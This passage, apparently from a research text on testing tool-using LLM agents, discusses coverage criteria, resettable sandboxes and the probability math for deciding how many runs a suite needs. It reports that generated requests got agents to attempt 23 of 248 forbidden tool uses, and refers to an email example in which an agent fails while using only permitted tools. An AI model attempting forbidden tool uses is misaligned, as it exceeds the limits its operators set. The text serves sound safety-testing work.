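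The agents may not follow that route. Across ten such systems, a language model had up to five attempts per item to write a request that exercised it. It succeeded for 45 of 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of 41 handovers. It also got agents to attempt 23 of the 248 forbidden uses. If a forbidden use counted as covered only when an agent attempted it, agents that always followed the rules would leave all 248 uncovered. Kahani and Bagherzadeh's formal criterion avoids this by also accepting a recorded refusal.

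A tester without access to the program can build the list from recorded conversations, as *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) does, but the list will omit any step that never occurred in them. The list can also be too coarse or too detailed. *AgentAssay* (2026) measures the share of an agent's tools that a suite uses, and notes that one trivial call to a tool counts as much as many varied ones. Covering every sequence of five calls would be impractical, since an agent with 40 tools, as in the ToolSafety environments, has more than 100 million of them. Covering each of the 1,600 ordered pairs of tools would be more realistic.

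The second requirement is a sandbox that the tester can reset. Otherwise an email sent in one test could change what the next test covers, and the minimum would depend on the order of the tests.

The judge and the version of the model must also stay fixed, and the tester has to decide what coverage means when the agent behaves differently from run to run. Suppose test i exercises item j with probability pᵢⱼ, and the tester wants at least a 95% chance of exercising each item. If runs are independent, the probabilities of missing an item multiply, so the condition for item j is

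Σᵢ −ln(1 − pᵢⱼ) ≥ ln 20 ≈ 3,

where the sum includes every run in the suite. If one test triggers a handover 60% of the time, each run contributes about 0.92, and four runs are enough. This is a form of the multicover problem in which each test contributes a different amount to each item. A solver could minimise the number of runs once the tester had estimated the probabilities, which itself takes many runs.

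A test suite can cover every item on such a list and still miss the failure in the email example. The agent used only permitted tools and called them in a sensible order, and a test with one matching contact would have covered the same steps. To catch the failure, the designers could require separate tests for each search tool where the search returns no match, one match and several matches. This adds three items per search tool, so the list stays finite. SafeAudit could suggest more items of this kind, but the designers would have to decide which to include before looking for the smallest suite.
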